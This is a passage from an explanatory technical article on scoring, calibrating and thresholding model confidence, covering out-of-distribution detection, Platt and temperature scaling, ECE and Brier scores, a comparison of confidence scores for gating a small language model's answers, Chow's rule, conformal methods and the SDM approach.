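
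If both groups follow normal distributions, the distance score has an AUROC of about 0.41. A classifier trained on labelled examples would learn that unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher values, and would reach 0.67 by ranking inputs on the value itself. This single feature reproduces the pattern in the hate-speech data, where the anomalous texts also had a more distant centre and a smaller spread.

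AUROC compares individual inputs, so mean distances don't fully determine the ranking. To test how much spread matters, Saghir moved the anomalous points away from or towards their own centre until both groups had the same spread. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, where the anomalous group had been more spread out. The adjustment needs the labels, so a working detector can't use it.

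Saghir then kept the features and the direction of the score fixed and tested them on other data. The ranking was again backwards for toxic comments, at 0.467, and for ironic tweets, at 0.435. The reversal was not general, since in ten further evaluations five results were clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the reversals were mild.

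### What to fix before the test

A detector has to specify the direction of its score, meaning whether high or low values indicate an anomaly. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so anyone who picks the better direction after seeing the test labels will never report less than 0.5. A useless score that gets 0.46 by chance then looks like a weak detector with 0.54. Choosing the direction on separate labelled data is legitimate, and in Saghir's four main tasks it raised the average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625. But such a detector has learned from examples of the anomaly, and the direction that works for hate speech is wrong for spam.

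Researchers should also fix the operating point by setting the threshold on familiar inputs excluded from the test. They can then report both the share of unfamiliar inputs the gate accepts and the share of familiar inputs it diverts, which avoids the ambiguity of FPR95.

Matching requires deciding which differences are irrelevant. Length is irrelevant if the gate should judge what a message says, but it may be a fair clue for a spam filter if real traffic shows the same difference in length. Reporting results with and without matching shows how much they depend on the matching.

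Finally, researchers must not use the OOD test data for tuning. Genç and colleagues chose between softmax and entropy scores on OpenOOD's validation images and used the test images only for the final evaluation. That precaution would not have detected the leaked memos, so researchers also need to check that the supposedly unfamiliar classes are in neither the classifier's training data nor the detector's reference set.

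## Turning a score into a calibrated probability

Most of the scores described so far are not probabilities. An operator may be able to use an energy score of 7 to judge that one input looks more familiar than another, but not to judge how often the system is right about such inputs. A high AUROC doesn't provide that frequency either. Even a softmax output, which has the form of a probability, can be far from the observed frequency of correct answers.

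Calibration methods add a map from the raw score to a probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No real system reaches this, but a fitted map can come close.

### Fitting the map

Engineers fit the map after training and leave the model itself unchanged:

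1. Run the system on cases it did not train on, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Choose the map that best predicts these labels from the scores.
3. Check the resulting probabilities on further labelled cases that played no part in the fitting.

The map from score to probability has to be fitted on new cases because a model may get nearly everything right on its training data. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes the extreme case, in which the model separates its training examples perfectly and a map fitted to them outputs only 0 and 1.

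Platt scaling passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(a·s + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Fitting means choosing a and b to minimise the average of −log q, where q is the probability the map assigns to the actual outcome. If the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = −5, a raw score of 5 becomes a probability of 0.27, 7.5 becomes 0.73 and 10 becomes 0.95.

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one number T before the softmax. ODIN does this too, but here engineers choose T to make the probabilities match the labels. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 98%. With T = 2, that falls to 82%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the predicted class.

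They also warn about small calibration sets. If the classifier gets every calibration case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every prediction certain. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise the model's confidence. As a similar safeguard, Platt scaling replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With 20 right answers in the calibration set, the target for a right answer is 21/22, or about 0.95.

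Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and averages neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so each gets 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five cases are too few to justify a probability of 0 or 1. The method can correct distortions that don't fit an S-shaped curve, but Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling and does worse when data are scarce.

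### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n cases into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|.

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m, acc_m is their accuracy and conf_m is their average score.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks, which were deeper and more accurate, were often badly overconfident. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with over 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, overfitted and raised the error to 25.5%.

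ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a score gives 0.6 to 50 inputs, all of which the system gets right, and 1.0 to another 50, of which it gets 30 right. The average score and the overall accuracy are both 0.8, so ECE is zero with a single bin. With a separate bin for each value, it is 0.4. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, therefore compares calibration methods mainly by how much they improve measures such as the Brier score. In its experiments, smooth maps did better than maps based on bins.

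The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better. Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

If ā is the overall accuracy, the parts are

- reliability = Σ_m (n_m / n) · (conf_m − acc_m)²
- resolution = Σ_m (n_m / n) · (acc_m − ā)²
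- uncertainty = ā(1 − ā).

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so zero is best. Resolution is high when some bins are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right, so no score can change it. (The split is exact when all the cases in a bin have the same score.)

Suppose a system receives 100 inputs in two groups of 50. It understands all 50 in the first group and 30 in the second, for a total of 80. The table compares three ways of scoring the inputs.

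| Scores | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for the first group, 0.6 for the second | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 for the first group, 0.3 for the second | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in every row. The first score, which gives every input 0.8, is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating, because any threshold accepts all 100 inputs or none. The second score is equally well calibrated, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts 50 inputs with no mistakes. The third score has the worst Brier score, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts the same 50 inputs. An engineer can turn it into the second score by mapping 0.7 to 1.0 and 0.3 to 0.6. Remapping can't make the first score useful for gating, because every input would still get the same value.

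### Eight scores for one language model

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared scores of both kinds on a real model, gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered 10,705 test questions, 98.5% of them from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage supplied with the question. The rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. An automatic grader compared the answers with reference answers and marked 81% as right, so the proportions of right and wrong answers are close to those in the example above.

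The main score came from what Alves and Vermeersch call a confidence score head. After the model writes its answer, the head reads the final layer's representation of the last token, a list of 2,304 numbers. It rescales each number to a standard range, giving z, and computes

p = σ(w·z + b).

The head has only 2,305 parameters, made up of the weights w and the constant b. It trains in under two minutes once the representations are stored, and the language model stays unchanged.

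For models whose internal activity is hidden, the researchers trained three "metamodels". A separate encoder converts the text of the passage, question and answer into numbers, which are each metamodel's only input. One metamodel classifies them with logistic regression, another with a random forest (an average over many decision trees), and the third with XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The researchers trained the head and the metamodels on about 75,000 graded answers.

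The other four scores needed no training on graded answers. The first was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, converted back to a probability. The second was a self-score, a confidence figure the model wrote with its answer. For the third, "LLM-as-judge", the same model graded its answer in a separate call. The fourth came from a typed-decision model.

A typed-decision model takes a text and a question whose answer has a fixed form, such as yes or no, a choice from named options, or a rating on a scale. It returns a probability for every option without generating text. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) credits a hosted model called Jev with introducing this format, under the name "System One". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the general design as one shared encoder with a separate output head for each type of question.

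Alves and Vermeersch asked Laya, an open model of this kind, whether each answer was correct. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) explains how Laya works. It puts the question, options and text into one sequence, with a slot in front of each option. A single pass through its 421 million parameters produces a representation at each slot, and a further layer turns each representation into a logit. A separate temperature for each question type then helps convert the logits into probabilities.

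| Score | AUROC | Resolution | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.064 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| Metamodel, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| Metamodel, random forest | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Metamodel, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.056 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Typed-decision model (Laya) | 0.74 | 0.029 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
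| LLM-as-judge | 0.72 | 0.029 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Self-score | 0.57 | 0.012 | 0.07 | 0.009 |

Anyone who chose by ECE before rescaling would pick one of the three scores that are worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The self-score is close to the useless constant in the example. It took only eight values across the test answers, mostly near the model's overall accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted nearly every right answer and 91% of the wrong ones, while the head accepted 76% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones.

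Laya's error is low for a different reason. Its scores spread over a continuous range and matched the observed frequencies well throughout, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped too much to separate the two sharply.

The head's large ECE came from underconfidence. Its training gave extra weight to wrong answers, which were the minority. The grader also accepted more of the test answers, because many test questions had several reference answers while each SQuAD training question had one. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, the head's reliability error fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

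With the original grades, Platt scaling alone cut the head's reliability error from 0.07 to 0.0001. The head's Brier score fell from 0.16, no better than a constant prediction, to 0.09, the best of the eight. The self-score's Brier score stayed at 0.15 because the self-score had little resolution.

The token log-probability did well only because the researchers averaged it over the tokens of the short answer. When they averaged it over everything the model wrote, including formatting and an explanation, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

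### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

Suppose a map g is strictly increasing, as Platt scaling is when a is positive. Then

s(x) ≥ τ exactly when g(s(x)) ≥ g(τ).

A gate that uses the new probabilities with the threshold g(τ) accepts the same inputs as before and makes the same mistakes. AUROC and the best achievable trade-off between coverage and accuracy also stay the same. The map changes only what the numbers mean, which matters to an operator who wants to read a score of 0.9 as a 10% risk of error.

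Isotonic regression can lose information because it gives some inputs with different scores the same probability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer code, found this in practice. It also found that calibration greatly reduced ECE and the Brier score but usually improved selective prediction only marginally.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two classes. It preserves the order of the classes for each input, but can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. In an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), image A has class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the other three. At a temperature of 0.3, A's top probability rises to 0.59 and B's to 0.77. The order reverses because lowering the temperature shrinks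 B's three 0.20 probabilities, relative to its top one, much more than it shrinks A's 0.40. ODIN deliberately uses the same effect at high temperatures to change the ranking.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about monotonic calibration. In its experiments, only calibrators that used more of the model's features meaningfully improved the ordering. The confidence head similarly benefits from extra information because it uses the model's internal representation, while the self-score relies on what the model writes about its own answer.

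### How many answers the gate could automate

Alves and Vermeersch then measured coverage. For each score, they looked for the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping those answers at least 90%, 95% or 97% accurate.

| Score | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Metamodel, random forest | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
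| Metamodel, XGBoost | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Token log-probability | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Metamodel, logistic regression | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| LLM-as-judge | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Typed-decision model (Laya) | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Self-score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The head's advantage at the 95% target is much larger than you would expect from its AUROC. Performance at a strict target depends on the answers with the highest scores, and the other methods ranked too many wrong answers near the top.

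At this target, a gate using the head would act on 621 of 1,000 answers, and about 31 of those would be wrong. It would send the other 379 to reviewers. About 43% of those would be wrong, so reviewers would spend their time mostly on doubtful cases. A gate using the best metamodel would send them 773 answers, of which 24% would be wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot compare gates with one that ranks answers perfectly, accepting every right answer before any wrong one. When 81% of answers are right, a perfect gate could automate 85% of all answers at the 95% target. The head still falls well short of that.

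The table uses the same answers to choose each threshold and to measure its coverage, which could make the results look better than they are. Alves and Vermeersch therefore repeated the test, choosing thresholds on nine tenths of the answers and measuring on the rest. The head met all three accuracy targets, with 61.9% coverage at the 95% target. The logistic-regression metamodel missed the 97% target. Its accepted answers were only 94.2% accurate on average, which is nearly twice the intended error rate.

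### Six new datasets

The researchers next applied the same head and metamodels, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. The datasets covered biomedicine, films, school textbooks, reading exams, questions that need arithmetic or comparison, and simple facts about people and things. Each question again came with a passage, but the language model got only 65% right.

| Score | Average AUROC | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
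|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.82 | 39.1% | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Metamodel, XGBoost | 0.73 | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Metamodel, random forest | 0.73 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Metamodel, logistic regression | 0.73 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Token log-probability | 0.73 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Typed-decision model (Laya) | 0.68 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLM-as-judge | 0.69 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
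| Self-score | 0.60 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The head had the highest AUROC on all six datasets. But on answers from a new source, its coverage at the 95% target fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even though the researchers chose a new threshold using those same answers. An operator would need labelled answers from the new source to find that threshold, and would probably do a little worse.

The fall happened partly because the head ranked the new answers less well and partly because the language model made more mistakes. The study doesn't separate the two effects. More mistakes make any accuracy target harder to meet. To reach 95% when 81% of answers are right, a gate must accept right answers at about 4.5 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When only 65% are right, the ratio must be about 10.

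The results come from one small model, and nearly all the original test questions came with a passage containing the answer. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the head's AUROC was 0.62 and the judge's was 0.66, but the difference is too uncertain to show which is better. The judge and the self-score relied on the same small model, and a larger one might assess answers much better. The head and metamodels had an advantage because they were trained on answers like those in the original test. Alves and Vermeersch left out methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, because they take more compute. The transfer test covered only question answering, and the language model may have seen some of the public datasets in training. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and their code is not public.

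### Calibration for a particular population

Calibration is an average over some population of inputs. Suppose a fire camera's labels for images scored 0.8 are right 95% of the time by day and 65% by night. If half of these images are taken at night, 80% of the labels are right overall, so a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, although it misstates the risk for both groups. In winter, when three quarters of the images might be taken at night, only 72.5% of the labels would be right, even with the same camera, model and mapping from scores to probabilities.

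The head's results vary similarly between datasets. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, it accepted 94% of correct answers to the simple factual questions but only 21% of correct answers to the textbook questions. It still ranked answers to the textbook questions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but the threshold was far too strict for them.

Across all six datasets, answers accepted at 0.5 were 88% accurate, compared with 95% in the original test. The language model's extra mistakes could account for most of that drop. Even if the gate had kept accepting 76% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers would have fallen to about 89%.

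The same applies to models marketed as calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a typed-decision model's output as a calibrated probability. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) objects that probabilities can add up to 1 without matching observed frequencies, and that calibration has to be tested for the data and conditions of use. Laya, for example, was well calibrated in Alves and Vermeersch's original test, but *Joint or Per-Option?* cites an independent reproduction that found it underconfident. Both findings can be correct if the test data differed.

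Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, calibration and test cases all come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the distribution changed. A gate's operator therefore needs fresh labelled cases whenever the inputs or the model change. These should include some cases that the gate accepted, because an operator who reviews only the diverted ones won't see that high scores have become too optimistic.

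Calibration on familiar inputs gives even less assurance about unfamiliar ones. The cat-and-dog classifier from earlier could be perfectly calibrated on photographs of both animals and still label an airplane "cat" with a probability of 0.95. The calibration set contained no airplanes, so the 0.95 isn't based on any observed frequency for such pictures.

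## Setting the threshold and acting on the result

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on how much harm errors cause, how much effort reviews take, and what the system can do instead. A calibrated probability alone isn't enough to set that threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, an error costs 20 and a correct automatic answer costs nothing. If the system is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). Acting is cheaper than a review when

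20(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.95.

This is Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, in which a case is rejected if its top class probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejection divided by the cost of an error. Here c is 1/20. If an error cost 5, the threshold would be 0.80, and if it cost 100, 0.99.

When some errors are worse than others, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and reject the input if even that loss exceeds the loss from rejection. Suppose a missed fire has a loss of 100 and a false alarm has a loss of 5. If an image has a 97% chance of showing cloud and a 3% chance of showing smoke, the expected loss is 3 for the label "cloud" and 4.85 for "smoke". The loss from a review is still 1, so the gate should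 divert the image even though "cloud" has a 97% chance of being correct.

Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 0.80, scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, the threshold is 0.95. If cases scored 0.96 are right only 85% of the time, acting on one costs 3 on average, three times as much as a review. The 0.95 threshold also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 2% of cases wrong, a review costs 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

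Operators may find it hard to measure a missed fire and an hour of staff time in the same units. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. The operator can fix the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise the error rate. They prove that, under either approach, the best gate accepts cases whose expected cost is below some threshold, diverts those above it, and may accept a random share of those exactly on it. The system in the calibration example understands all of one group of 50 inputs and 30 of another 50. To keep the error rate at 5%, a gate can accept the whole first group and about 7 inputs chosen at random from the second.

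However, each of those 7 inputs has a 40% chance of being misunderstood. At the costs above, acting on one costs 8 on average, while reviewing it costs 1. Alves and Vermeersch based their coverage figures on a target of 95% accuracy among accepted cases. That target is therefore weaker than requiring every accepted case to have at least a 95% chance of being right.

### Base rates and the cost of alarms

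A detector's results also depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 10,000 inputs arrive each day.

| | 1% unfamiliar | 20% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs diverted | 495 | 400 |
| Unfamiliar inputs diverted | 60 | 1,200 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 11% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 40 | 800 |
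| Share of accepted inputs that are unfamiliar | 0.4% | 9.5% |

An accepted input is more than 20 times as likely to be unfamiliar in the second case as in the first. But an operator who judged the gate by the share of its alarms that were correct would think it worked badly in the first case and well in the second.

A gate can be worth having even if only 11% of its alarms are true. If the system gets every unfamiliar input wrong and every familiar one right, the 555 reviews cost 555 and prevent 60 errors that would have cost 1,200. At these rates, reviews cost less than the errors they prevent as long as more than one alarm in 20 is true. If only 0.1% of inputs were unfamiliar, about 1% of alarms would be true, and the reviews would cost about four times as much as the errors they prevented.

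Staff time sets another limit. At two minutes each, 555 reviews a day take 18.5 hours, most of it spent on familiar inputs. If the unfamiliar share rose to 20%, the gate would raise 1,600 alarms a day, which would take 53 hours to review. Reviewers would then fall behind at a time when most of the alarms were true. The operator needs to decide in advance what happens to cases that nobody has time to review, because letting them through by default would defeat the purpose of the gate. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in eight cases out of nine may also start approving cases without checking them properly.

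The alarm rate can at least help detect a change in the share of unfamiliar inputs. For this detector, the alarm rate equals 5% plus 0.55 times that share, so a rise from 5.6% to 16% suggests that the share has grown from 1% to 20%. This estimate is wrong if the detector's error rates have also changed.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods set thresholds without assuming that a score is a calibrated probability. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the approach in 1998. A speech system could use it as follows to test whether a recording is familiar:

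1. Set aside 999 familiar recordings that played no part in training, and score each one.
2. Score the new recording.
3. Count the reference recordings that score as low as the new one or lower. Suppose there are 4.
4. Add 1 to the count and to the number of references, so that both include the new recording, and divide: p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.
5. Divert the recording if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

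If the new recording comes from the same source as the references, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the lowest 50 is 5%, so the gate diverts at most 5% of familiar recordings on average. This holds for any score, even one that is bad at separating familiar recordings from unfamiliar ones.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the reference cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The 5% is an average over possible reference sets. With any one set of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

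The 5% limit applies only to familiar recordings and doesn't guarantee that the gate will reject unfamiliar ones. A gate that scored recordings at random would meet the limit and still accept 95% of unfamiliar recordings. The chance that a recording with p = 0.005 is familiar depends on the base rate of familiar recordings and on how often unfamiliar recordings get p-values that low, so it need not be 0.5%.

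Conformal methods can also produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 95% of the time. A gate might then act whenever the set has only one label. But the guarantee does not apply separately to sets of a given size, as Schmaltz (2025) points out in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*. Suppose a yes/no classifier returns both labels for 500 inputs and a single label for another 500, and 50 of the single labels are wrong. The sets contain the right label 95% of the time, but a gate that acts on the single labels is wrong 10% of the time.

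### Conformal risk control and abstention

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average of a chosen loss. For a gate, the loss can be 1 when it accepts a case that the system gets wrong, and 0 otherwise. Making the threshold stricter can only reduce this loss. With n labelled cases, the operator picks the lowest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

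With 999 labelled cases and α = 0.05, the gate may accept up to 49 errors. If the next case is exchangeable with those cases, the chance that the gate accepts it and the system gets it wrong is at most 5%.

If at most 5% of all cases can be both accepted and wrong, and the gate accepts half of all cases, up to 10% of the accepted cases can be wrong. To check the error rate among accepted cases, an operator can fix a threshold and test it on fresh cases. If the gate accepts 59 cases and all are right, the operator can be 95% confident that this rate is below 5%, because a gate with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right. An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one needs stronger evidence.

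Conformal abstention applies risk control to a language model's answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues score a question by how well the model's repeated answers agree. The model abstains when the score falls below a threshold chosen to limit the rate of wrong answers. A model that never answers would meet any limit, so the guarantee is useful only if the model also answers a large share of questions.

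### When the inputs change

All these guarantees can fail when new inputs come from a different source. If a new microphone lowers the scores of familiar recordings, the gate may divert 30% of them instead of 5%. It may also accept many more errors. Schmaltz calibrated a conformal method at the 95% level on movie reviews and accepted a prediction only when its set contained a single label. With Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft language model, the accepted labels were 96% accurate on new movie reviews and 85% accurate on social media posts. With a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, accuracy fell from 95% to 77%.

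One correction gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs. In the version that Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues published in 2019, each case has a weight w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), which measures how much more common such inputs have become. The p-value is then

p = (weight of references scoring as low or lower + weight of the new case) / (weight of all references + weight of the new case).

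Suppose 200 of a fire camera's 999 reference images show night scenes, about 20%, but night scenes now make up 60% of the camera's images. Night images get a weight of 3 and day images a weight of 0.5. If only 4 references score as low as a new night image or lower, and all 4 are night images, weighting raises p from 0.005 to 0.015, so the new image looks less unusual now that night images are more common.

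The operator has to know or estimate these weights, and the reference set must already contain some images of the new kind. If it has no night images, for example, there are none to weight more heavily. Weighting therefore helps when familiar conditions become more or less common, but not when an entirely new condition appears.

Online methods adjust the threshold as results come in. Applied to a gate, the rule that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 becomes

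new τ = old τ + γ(error − α),

where "error" is 1 if the gate has just accepted a mistake and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an accepted mistake raises the threshold by 0.0095, and any other case lowers it by 0.0005. The two movements balance when one case in 20 is an accepted mistake. Over a long run, the rate approaches 5% without any assumption about the source of the inputs. A 2024 version by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates lets the steps shrink, so the threshold can settle when the inputs are stable.

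The online guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a gate can accept a burst of errors during a sudden change and still meet the guarantee by rejecting too many cases afterwards. The operator also has to find out which accepted cases were wrong, and soon enough to adjust the threshold. These methods are therefore a poor fit for rare errors that do serious harm.

### The similarity-distance-magnitude approach

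Schmaltz takes another route, which makes the probability itself depend on how close an input is to the training data. The similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) function replaces softmax in a small network that runs on a language model's representations:

SDM(i) = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_k (2 + q)^(d·z_k).

- Magnitude, z, is the logit, as in softmax.
- Similarity, q, comes from ranking the training examples from nearest to farthest. It counts how many in a row, starting with the nearest, the network labelled correctly and with the same label as the new input.
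- Distance, d, runs from 1 to 0. It is the share of held-out calibration cases that lay farther from their nearest training example than the new input does. Schmaltz computes this share for each class and uses the lowest.

For two classes with logits of 3 and 0, softmax gives a top probability of 0.95. With q = 8 and d = 0.9, SDM gives 0.998. If the nearest training example has a different label, so that q = 0, and d is 0.1, SDM gives 0.55. When the input is farther from the training data than any calibration case, d is 0 and SDM gives each class 0.5.

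The full gate adds a second check. It searches the calibration data for a region, defined mainly by high q, in which at least 95% of the cases from each class exceed a threshold of at least 0.95. The gate diverts new inputs outside that region to other handling, and if no such region exists, it rejects everything.

Schmaltz tested the gate on movie reviews like those in the training data, on social media posts, and on true-or-false statements written by a language model. The table shows results with Phi-3.5 and a 95% target. Each cell gives the accuracy of the accepted labels, then the approximate coverage.

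| Method | Movie reviews | Social media posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93% / 98% | 78% / 96% | 84% / 96% |
| Temperature scaling | 95% / 90% | 84% / 79% | 88% / 75% |
| Conformal sets with one label | 96% / 89% | 85% / 77% | 89% / 50% |
| Bayesian last layer | 99% / 82% | 94% / 7% | 88% / 38% |
| SDM | 99% / 68% | 100% / under 2% | 100% / 12% |

SDM was the only method in the table to meet the target on all three datasets, but on the shifted data it did so by rejecting almost everything. Its perfect result on statements comes from about 30 accepted cases, too few to show that the error rate is below 5%. The comparison was closer with Mixtral, where the Bayesian method accepted about 12% of the posts with 96% accuracy and SDM accepted about 2% with 95%. However, the Bayesian method's errors were less evenly spread, since only 79% of its accepted "negative" labels were right.

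An earlier paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025), describes the estimates as "remarkably robust" to changes in the data. In its test on the social media posts, the gate rejected all 4,750, although the underlying model labelled 77% of them correctly. A perfect gate could have accepted about 81% of the posts and still met the target. A more lenient version of SDM accepted 35% of them, but only 82% of those labels were correct.

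The best evidence for SDM comes from four-choice exam questions answered by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On MMLU, a standard set of such questions, accepting answers with a stated confidence of at least 95% gave 95% accuracy and 35% coverage. On harder questions from MMLU-Pro, the same rule gave 86% accuracy and 16% coverage. SDM reached 96% accuracy on both sets, with coverage of 38% on MMLU and 22% on MMLU-Pro. But the harder questions had the same format as the training questions, so this was a fairly mild shift. SDM used only seven numbers from GPT-4o's output, so it can work without access to a model's internal activity.

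In Schmaltz's tests, SDM usually rejected shifted inputs rather than accepting them with false confidence, but this doesn't show that it is robust in general. The argument for its accuracy target still depends on the data being exchangeable. SDM also shares a weakness with other distance scores. If a classifier represents an airplane much as it represents cats, q and d can both be high, and SDM will make the wrong label look more certain.

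### What the system does with a diverted case

| Action | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The user can supply a missing detail | The user is absent or doesn't know |
| Defer to a person | An expert can judge the case | Reviewers are too few or too slow |
| Use a safe fallback | A cautious default exists and time is short | Waiting or slowing down also does harm |
| Stop | The task is impossible or the next step is irreversible | The task is left half done |

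*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses a conformal set to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave should ask which bowl to use if there is a metal one and a plastic one.

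KnowNo guarantees that the robot completes the task at a chosen rate, provided that new scenes are exchangeable with the calibration scenes and people choose correctly when asked for help. The rate includes cases where a person helped. The guarantee does not apply separately to actions the robot takes alone, for the same reason that conformal sets give no guarantee for single labels.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes research on agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared rules for when it should do so.

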